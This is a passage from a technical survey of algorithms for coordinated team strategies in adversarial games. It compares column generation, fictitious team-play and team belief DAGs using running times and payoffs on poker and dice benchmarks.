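Farina and colleagues reported that their own step-by-step method, fictitious team-play, was much faster than column generation. In seven-card Kuhn poker it took 24 minutes to reduce its error to 0.5% of the range of payoffs, while column generation took 2 hours 50 minutes. But the range is six chips, so that error is 0.03 chips, slightly more than the 0.0285 chips per hand that the team won when both sides used their average strategies from 1,000 steps. Column generation gives an exact answer, so the Kuhn poker comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In Leduc poker, a larger game with two betting rounds, column generation ran out of memory.

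### A few well-chosen strategies are often enough

*Faster Algorithms*, first posted in 2020, combines a shared draw with private randomness. It uses semi-randomised profiles, in which one partner follows a fixed plan while the other randomises privately at each decision. These profiles include every joint plan, and each is a combination of behavioural strategies, so by the convex-hull theorem their mixtures also give every coordinated strategy.

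The paper limits the team to a shared draw among one, two or three such profiles and computes the best guarantee. The next table shows some of the results.

| Game | Opponent acts | One profile | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | Second | 0.0018 | 0.0246 | 0.0265 | 0.0265 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | Last | −0.0417 | −0.0417 | −0.0417 | −0.0417 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | Second | 0.0128 | 0.0367 | 0.0376 | 0.0380 |
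| Goofspiel, 3 cards each | Second | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3-sided | Second | 0.2099 | 0.2554 | 0.2562 | 0.2562 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | Last | 0.1840 | 0.2448 | 0.2815 | 0.2926 |

Three profiles reach or nearly reach the optimum in most of these games, but in Leduc poker they fall 4% short, and 11% short when the opponent acts first. A single profile involves no shared draw, so where one profile is already optimal, as in four-card Kuhn poker with the opponent acting last, a coordination device does not improve the team's payoff.

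For the earlier question about four-card Kuhn poker with the opponent acting second, the table gives an exact value of 0.0265 chips per hand with joint plans. The best guarantee that Farina and colleagues found for partners who randomise separately was 0.0237, so joint plans add at most 0.0028 chips, less than a third of the reported gain of 0.0098.

*Faster Algorithms* also speeds up column generation by describing the team's strategy with pairs of the partners' sequences instead of outcomes. This often takes more numbers, but it makes a best reply easier to find. The algorithm first searches using only the obvious linear constraints, and runs a slower integer program only if the team can't carry out the result. It never needed the integer program in Goofspiel. The algorithm also starts with a list of joint plans from 1,000 rounds of simulated play, which cut the time for three-sided Liar's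 dice from 11 minutes to under two.

The following times are for an opponent who acts last, with a limit of six hours.

| Game | Sequences per player | Outcomes | Celli and Gatti's method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 33 | 312 | 27 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 97 | 17,160 | Over 6 hours | 17 seconds |
| Goofspiel, 3 cards each | 1,630 | 1,296 | 30 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
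| Liar's dice, 3-sided | 1,021 | 13,797 | Over 6 hours | 1 min 41 s |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided | 10,921 | 262,080 | Over 6 hours | Over 6 hours |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 457 | 4,500 | Over 6 hours | 5 min 20 s |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks | 801 | 16,908 | Over 6 hours | 1 h 30 min |

Carminati and colleagues tested a later refinement of this method in 2026. It solved 12-card Kuhn poker in 1.4 seconds and four-sided Liar's dice in 3 hours 19 minutes, both to an accuracy of 0.0001, but couldn't solve a version of Leduc poker with 1.3 million positions within six hours. Their values match the earlier ones for Kuhn poker and three-sided Liar's dice, but not for Leduc poker, where they found 0.215 for the three-rank game instead of 0.2926. The two papers may have used different rules, so the Leduc figures are less certain than the rest.

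## Transformed games in which behavioural strategies suffice

Column generation searches among joint plans without changing the game. Researchers have also tried changing the game so that the fast methods for two players with perfect recall apply to a team. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, but they write that team members must adopt normal-form strategies to compute a TMECor.

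Their reason, that behavioural strategies can't express the correlation between teammates, holds in the original tree, as in the matching game and the secret-bit game. By Kuhn's theorem, they fail there because of what the coordinator forgets. If a different game offers the team the same possibilities and its coordinator forgets nothing, behavioural strategies in that game are enough. Qiu and colleagues themselves convert the team's game into a two-player game and solve it with a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts local probabilities without listing plans. Their statement is therefore too strong, because the team needs to correlate its choices but can describe the result without a normal-form strategy.

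### A hidden first move

Farina and colleagues built such a game in 2018 and called it the auxiliary game. They choose one of two partners as the pivot and add a move at the root, where the team picks the pivot's whole plan. The opponent doesn't see this move. The pivot then follows the plan automatically, so only the other partner on the team still makes decisions.

In the matching game, with player 1 as the pivot, the root has two branches, A and B. Player 2's single information set splits into two, one in each branch. The team picks A or B with probability 1/2 each, then plays C after A and D after B. The strategy is behavioural because it sets the probabilities at each information set separately, and it guarantees 1, as the shared coin did.

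In the secret-bit game, the root has four branches because player 1 has four plans. The team chooses "tell the truth" or "lie" with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 can decode the announcement in either branch.

The merged player in the auxiliary game has perfect recall. It remembers its move at the root because it has separate information sets in each branch. Below the root it knows only what the second partner knows, and that partner forgets nothing. It never sees the pivot's cards, so it has no knowledge of them to forget. The opponent's information sets span all the branches, and their number is unchanged.

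Farina and colleagues prove that the two games allow exactly the same realisations. To carry out a strategy from the auxiliary game, the partners secretly draw the pivot's plan using the strategy's probabilities at the root. Each branch corresponds to one of the semi-randomised profiles that *Faster Algorithms* later used.

The transformed game still contains every plan, each as an action at the root. In seven-card Kuhn poker the pivot has 28 information sets, so the root has 2²⁸ branches, or about 268 million. With three teammates, each branch must specify a plan for two of them, so the number of branches is the number of plans for one multiplied by the number for the other.

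### Fictitious team-play

Farina and colleagues avoid building this enormous tree. Their algorithm, fictitious team-play, adapts a method from 1951 called fictitious play, in which each side repeatedly finds its best reply to the other side's average past play. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the team's best reply to the opponent's average strategy. This consists of one plan for the pivot and a strategy for the other partner.
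2. Include that reply in the team's average strategy.
3. Find the opponent's best reply to the new average, and include it in the opponent's average strategy.

In one possible run on the matching game, the team's replies alternate between AC and BD. The average strategy guarantees 1 after an even number of rounds and 1 − 1/*t* after an odd number *t*, which is 0 after one round and 2/3 after three. The average approaches the shared coin, although each reply is a fixed pair of actions that the opponent could exploit.

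After *t* rounds the team has used at most *t* branches of the auxiliary game, and the algorithm stores only those. The slow step is finding the team's best reply, which is NP-hard. Farina and colleagues wrote an integer program with binary variables for the pivot's sequences only. They ran it alongside Celli and Gatti's version, stopped both after 15 seconds and kept the better answer. Column generation can't cut its searches short like this, because it can stop only once it has proof that no better joint plan exists.

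The next table gives the time each method took when the opponent acted second. The percentages are the remaining error as a share of the payoff range, which is six chips in Kuhn poker and 21 in Leduc poker.

| Game | Error of 2% | Error of 1% | Error of 0.5% | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | Under 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | Under 1 s |
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 4 s | 30 s | 1 min 12 s | 9 s |
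| Kuhn poker, 5 cards | 44 s | 4 min 15 s | 8 min 57 s | 1 min 58 s |
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 43 s | 8 min 30 s | 23 min 32 s | 25 min 26 s |
| Kuhn poker, 7 cards | 2 min 15 s | 6 min 31 s | 23 min 49 s | 2 h 50 min |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 14 min 5 s | 1 h 35 min | Over 24 h | Out of memory |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks | 11 min 8 s | 6 h 51 min | Over 24 h | Out of memory |

Column generation solved the four- and five-card games exactly before fictitious team-play reached an error of 1%. Fictitious team-play was clearly ahead only with seven cards and in Leduc poker, where its answers were rough. In Leduc poker, a 1% error is 0.21 chips, about what the team won per hand in the three-rank game when both sides used their average strategies from 1,000 rounds. In the four-rank game, the team won 0.14 chips per hand in the same test, but its strategy guaranteed only −0.03.

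### Neural networks with a shared signal

Andrea Celli and colleagues in 2019, and Federico Cacciamani and colleagues in 2021, tried to learn coordinated strategies instead of calculating them. A random signal that only the partners see replaces the hidden first move. Each partner has a neural network that takes the signal and the partner's own observations as input and outputs a probability for each action. The signal has no meaning at first and must gain one through training. In the matching game, two signal values are enough if the networks learn to play AC after one and BD after the other.

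By the convex-hull theorem, a signal with enough values can reproduce any coordinated strategy. The difficulty is ensuring that training finds a good strategy. Cacciamani and colleagues trained the team centrally and stored its past play in a buffer, from which the members' networks could learn to use the signal.

Carminati and colleagues (2022) point out that both methods have theoretical guarantees only if teammates see the same things, including the results of chance moves, which rules out poker. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* explains why the 2021 method has this limit. The method needs a version of the game in which the information sets are split until the coordinator has perfect recall. This split is harmless in the matching game, because a shared coin already helps the team as much, but in the secret-bit game it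 would show player 2 the secret bit.

The guarantees therefore cover games in which the coordinator forgets only its own actions. A later method, the team belief DAG, solves those games in polynomial time without training and also handles teammates with different cards. It has replaced the learned signals for computing a TMECor with a guarantee.

### An instruction for every possible card

The later method starts from an idea in control theory. In 2013 Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis studied controllers who share a goal but receive different information. They imagined a coordinator who knows only the information the controllers all have in common. Because the right action may depend on what a controller knows privately, the coordinator gives each controller a prescription, which names an action for each piece of private information that controller might have.

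Suppose players 2 and 3 are partners in three-card Kuhn poker and player 1 has checked. An imaginary coordinator sees the bets but no cards. It might prescribe "bet with the King or the Jack, check with the Queen" for player 2, one of 2³ = 8 possible prescriptions. Player 2 looks at their card and bets. The coordinator can now rule out that player 2 holds the Queen, which leaves four of the six deals, and it issues a prescription to player 3.

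The partners don't need to communicate during play. Before the game, they agree on the coordinator's strategy and a secret list of random numbers. Each partner then uses the public bets and this list to work out what the coordinator would prescribe, and they always get the same answer. They can make each random choice when they come to it instead of drawing a complete joint plan beforehand. Partners with only private coins couldn't do this, because they would work out different prescriptions.

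Nayyar and colleagues' model had no opponent, so the coordinator did not need to randomise. Carminati and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to adversarial team games, where the opponent also sees the public actions and the coordinator must keep its choice of prescription unpredictable.

In the secret-bit game, for example, the coordinator doesn't see the bit. It first chooses a prescription for player 1, either to tell the truth or to lie, with probability 1/2 each. Suppose player 1 then announces 1.

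| Prescription for player 1 | Probability | What the coordinator knows after hearing 1 | Prescription for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the true bit | 1/2 | The bit is 1 | Guess 1 |
| Announce the opposite | 1/2 | The bit is 0 | Guess 0 |
| Always announce 1 | 0 | The bit could be either | Any guess |
| Always announce 0 | 0 | This can't happen | None |

The opponent knows these probabilities but not which prescription the coordinator chose, so the random choice hides the bit as the secret coin did. The team's expected payoff is again 0. If the coordinator chose the truthful prescription with probability 3/4, the opponent could believe every announcement and be right three times in four. The team's expected payoff would then fall to 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2.

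The coordinator's strategy here is behavioural, with one local choice between prescriptions at the start and another after each combination of prescription and announcement. Unlike the merged player in the original tree, this coordinator has perfect recall, because it never sees anything it must later forget. Its larger set of actions makes up for the information it doesn't see.

Carminati and colleagues (2022) prove that every Nash equilibrium of the converted game gives a TMECor of the original, and vice versa. Their conversion requires every player to know who has moved so far. A game in which players know only how many moves have been made can be rewritten to meet this condition, and its size then grows at most in proportion to the number of players times the square of the number of positions.

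The drawback is the number of prescriptions. A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. With only two actions, a single decision would have 2¹³²⁶ prescriptions, a number with 400 digits.

### The belief game

In 2026, Carminati and colleagues refined the coordinator's knowledge. They link two positions at the same depth of the tree if one of the team's information sets contains both, or contains a later position reached from each. A belief is a group of positions connected by these links, directly or through other positions. If two positions are in different beliefs, the whole team can tell them apart and will never confuse them later.

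At each belief in the belief game, the coordinator names an action for every information set that overlaps that belief. This rules out some of the next positions. The remaining positions fall into one or more linked groups, and the coordinator learns which group contains the actual position. That group becomes its next belief.

In the secret-bit game, the positions "bit 0" and "bit 1" are linked at player 1's turn because player 2 might hear the same announcement after either, even though player 1 can tell them apart. If the coordinator prescribes the truth, the two possible next positions are "bit 0, announced 0" and "bit 1, announced 1". No information set connects them, so each forms a separate belief, and the coordinator learns which one was reached. If the coordinator prescribes "always announce 0", both next positions lie in player 2's information set for that announcement, so they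 form a single belief.

A plan for the coordinator in the belief game chooses a prescription at every belief it can reach. Together these prescriptions specify one action at each of the team's information sets that can be reached. Carminati and colleagues prove that this gives a one-to-one match between the joint plans of the two games, once we merge those that differ only in unused instructions, and that matching plans earn the same payoffs. The proof requires that players always know how many moves have been made, but it allows a team on each side.

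The 2022 coordinator separated positions only by information that is public whatever the team does. The new one also uses its own earlier prescriptions to rule out positions. If two positions are linked only through a third that the team's earlier choices exclude, the coordinator can separate the two. This makes its beliefs and prescriptions smaller. Carminati and colleagues designed a family of games to show how much this can matter. In one of them, the graph had about 1,000 edges with the new beliefs and 30 million with public information alone.

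### Merging repeated beliefs

The belief game is a tree, so it has a separate branch for every way of arriving at the same belief. Suppose the bit, the announcement and both guesses in the secret-bit game are all 0. The coordinator could have prescribed either the truth or "always announce 0", so the tree contains two copies of this outcome for the team. If a new round begins whenever play ends there, the number of copies doubles with each round and exceeds a million after 20 rounds.

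The copies are unnecessary because what can happen next depends only on which positions are still possible, not on the coordinator's earlier prescriptions. Carminati and colleagues therefore merge all the copies of a belief into one. The result is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, in which several paths can lead to the same point but no path returns to a point it has left. They call it the team belief DAG. In the repeated game, it grows by the same amount with each round instead of doubling. Their algorithm builds the graph from the original game without first constructing the larger tree.

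The team's strategy is a set of non-negative weights on the graph. The weight at the start is 1, and at every belief *B*

total weight arriving at *B* = sum of the weights of the prescriptions chosen at *B*.

This is the sequence form, except that weight can now arrive at a decision from several places. The constraints are still linear, and division again gives the local probabilities. For a team with perfect recall, the graph reduces to the sequence form once we remove redundant points.

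A version of counterfactual regret minimisation works on the graph and makes the same choices as it would in the full tree. After *T* rounds, its error is at most proportional to

|*H*| × √(*k* log *b* / *T*),

where |*H*| is the number of positions in the original game, *b* is the largest number of actions at any decision, and *k* measures how much the teammates' information differs. Four times as many rounds halve this bound. The time for each round is proportional to the number of edges in the graph, so the size of the graph decides whether the method is practical.

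### The size of the graph

To define *k*, Carminati and colleagues take a group of positions that are linked before the team's choices exclude any of them. They list each team member's most recent information set on the way to each position in the group, including the set of the member now moving. *k* is the length of the longest such list in the game. In the secret-bit game, the list for player 2 after the announcement 0 contains player 1's two information sets, one for each bit, and player 2's own, so *k* = 3. In Kuhn poker with *r* cards and two partners, *k* is 2*r*, because each partner might hold any of the cards. If teammates always know the same things, *k* is 1.

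They prove that the graph has at most

|*H*| × (*b* + 1)ᵏ⁺¹

edges. For each information set on a list, either the team's plan never reaches it or it takes one of at most *b* actions there. That gives *b* + 1 possibilities for each set, and at most (*b* + 1)ᵏ combinations for the list. Each combination determines which positions in the group are possible and what the team does at them. A group of *n* positions then needs at most *nb* further edges, or *n*(*b* + 1) if we also count the edges for the prescriptions. Adding up over all the groups gives the bound, because every position belongs to exactly one group.

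The secret-bit game has 31 positions, two actions at each decision and *k* = 3, so the bound is 31 × 3⁴ = 2,511 edges. The bound for the belief game, before merging, is *b*²ᵏᵈ⁺ᵈ, where *d* is the depth of the original tree. With *d* = 4 this is 2²⁸, or about 268 million positions. Both bounds are far above the true sizes, but comparing them shows the effect of removing the depth from the exponent.

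Adding a card to Kuhn poker raises *k* by two, which multiplies (*b* + 1)ᵏ by nine. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, *k* can reach 2 × 1,326 = 2,652. This is far smaller than the number of positions, but it makes (*b* + 1)ᵏ too large to be practical.

When each side's coordinator always remembers its own side's actions, a choice among many actions can be split into a series of yes-or-no choices, which changes the factor (*b* + 1)ᵏ to 3ᵏ. Carminati and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to find cliques in a network, no method can remove *b* in this way for every game.

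### Where column generation still wins

Carminati and colleagues compared the graph with the refined column generation method on three-player games in which the opponent acts last. Each method had 60 gigabytes of memory and six hours. The times below include setup and are for an accuracy of 0.0001.

| Game | Positions | *k* | Positions in the belief game | Edges in the team's graph | Time with the graph | Column generation |
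|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 3 cards | 151 | 6 | 2,119 | 918 | Under 0.01 s | Under 0.01 s |
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 3,001 | 12 | 6.8 million | 336,944 | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 618 million | 15.6 million | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | Not built | Not built | Out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks | 12,688 | 6 | 1.3 million | 49,005 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
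| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 million | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets a round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 178 million | 4.2 million | 43 s | Over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 3-sided | 27,622 | 6 | 71 million | 215,967 | 1.2 s | 11 s |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided | 524,225 | 8 | Not built | 13.7 million | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

In three-card Kuhn poker, a graph with 918 edges can describe everything the partners can do with their 16,777,216 joint plans. Merging helps most in deep trees, such as those of Liar's dice. With three-sided dice, the graph is more than 300 times smaller than the belief game.

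The number of positions doesn't reliably predict which method will be faster. The largest Leduc game has nearly 40 times as many positions as 12-card Kuhn poker, but each player's hidden card has only two possible ranks, so *k* is 4 and the graph stays manageable. In 12-card Kuhn poker, *k* is 24 and the graph doesn't fit in memory. Column generation doesn't have to represent everything the team could do, and in Kuhn poker it can stop after a few joint plans. Carminati and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches to build only the parts of the graph that are needed.

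The column generation program handled only three-player games, so there is no comparison for larger ones. The graph method solved a 524,225-position game of Liar's dice with six players and two-sided dice. It took 15 seconds for three players against three and 1 minute 42 seconds for five against one. The team of five has more private information to track, which raises *k* from 6 to 10.

### A transformation that looks too small

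Qiu and colleagues use a different coordinator, which acts for one member at a time and sees that member's card. Before each of the team's decisions, they add a branching point for the cards the teammates might hold. The resulting games stay small. For example, six-card Kuhn poker grows from 3,001 positions to 23,161, whereas it grows to 34 million in their reproduction of the 2022 conversion. They state that a Nash equilibrium of the new game is equivalent to a TMECor of the original.

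This is doubtful. In the secret-bit game, their coordinator would see the bit when acting for player 1, and then act for player 2, who has heard only the announcement. If it has forgotten the bit by then, it has imperfect recall, and its behavioural strategies can guarantee only −1/2 instead of 0. The added branches don't help, because the coordinator can't tell them apart. If it still remembers the bit, it knows something that player 2 doesn't. That knowledge wouldn't change the value of the secret-bit game, but in the spy game with ten actions it would raise the team's value from 1/10 to 1, which the real team can't achieve.

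The size of the new game is another reason for doubt. For the same transformation, *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving* gives a size bound proportional to ((*n* − 1)*m*)² when two teammates move in turn, with *n* possible cards and *m* actions each. This bound is polynomial, although finding a TMECor is NP-hard.

The transformation assumes that teammates see each other's actions, and the problem is still hard in that case. In the 3-SAT game, player 1 gives a value to a variable, and player 2 tries to name that variable from a clause. Suppose player 2 hears the value, and each clause needs either at least one of its three variables to be true or at least one to be false. With a clause of the first kind, the team can win only if player 1 says "true", and player 2 still has to name a single variable. The team's best chance of winning is therefore the same as before, one third of the largest fraction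 of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Deciding whether an assignment can satisfy every clause is NP-complete even when the clauses are restricted in this way.

If the transformed game always had perfect recall and the same value as the original, linear programming would solve these puzzles in polynomial time. So unless P = NP, the transformed game must lack perfect recall or have a different value for at least some games.

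The experiments don't settle whether the method works in poker. Qiu and colleagues report running times and how quickly the error falls, but not the payoffs their strategies earn, so we can't compare those payoffs with known values. Kuhn poker is also a weak test. Joint plans add less than a hundredth of a chip per hand to the guarantees found for it, so a method that missed this gain entirely would still look nearly right.

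The largest speed-up *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving* reports is 694 times, in six-card Kuhn poker, where the new method took 144 seconds and the baseline was stopped at 100,000 seconds. The baseline was the paper's own reproduction of the 2022 method, whose original program wasn't public. In the three-card game, 20,000 rounds took 1,740 seconds with the new method and 5,878 with the baseline, a factor of 3.4. On different hardware, the team belief DAG solved six-card Kuhn poker in 1.2 seconds.
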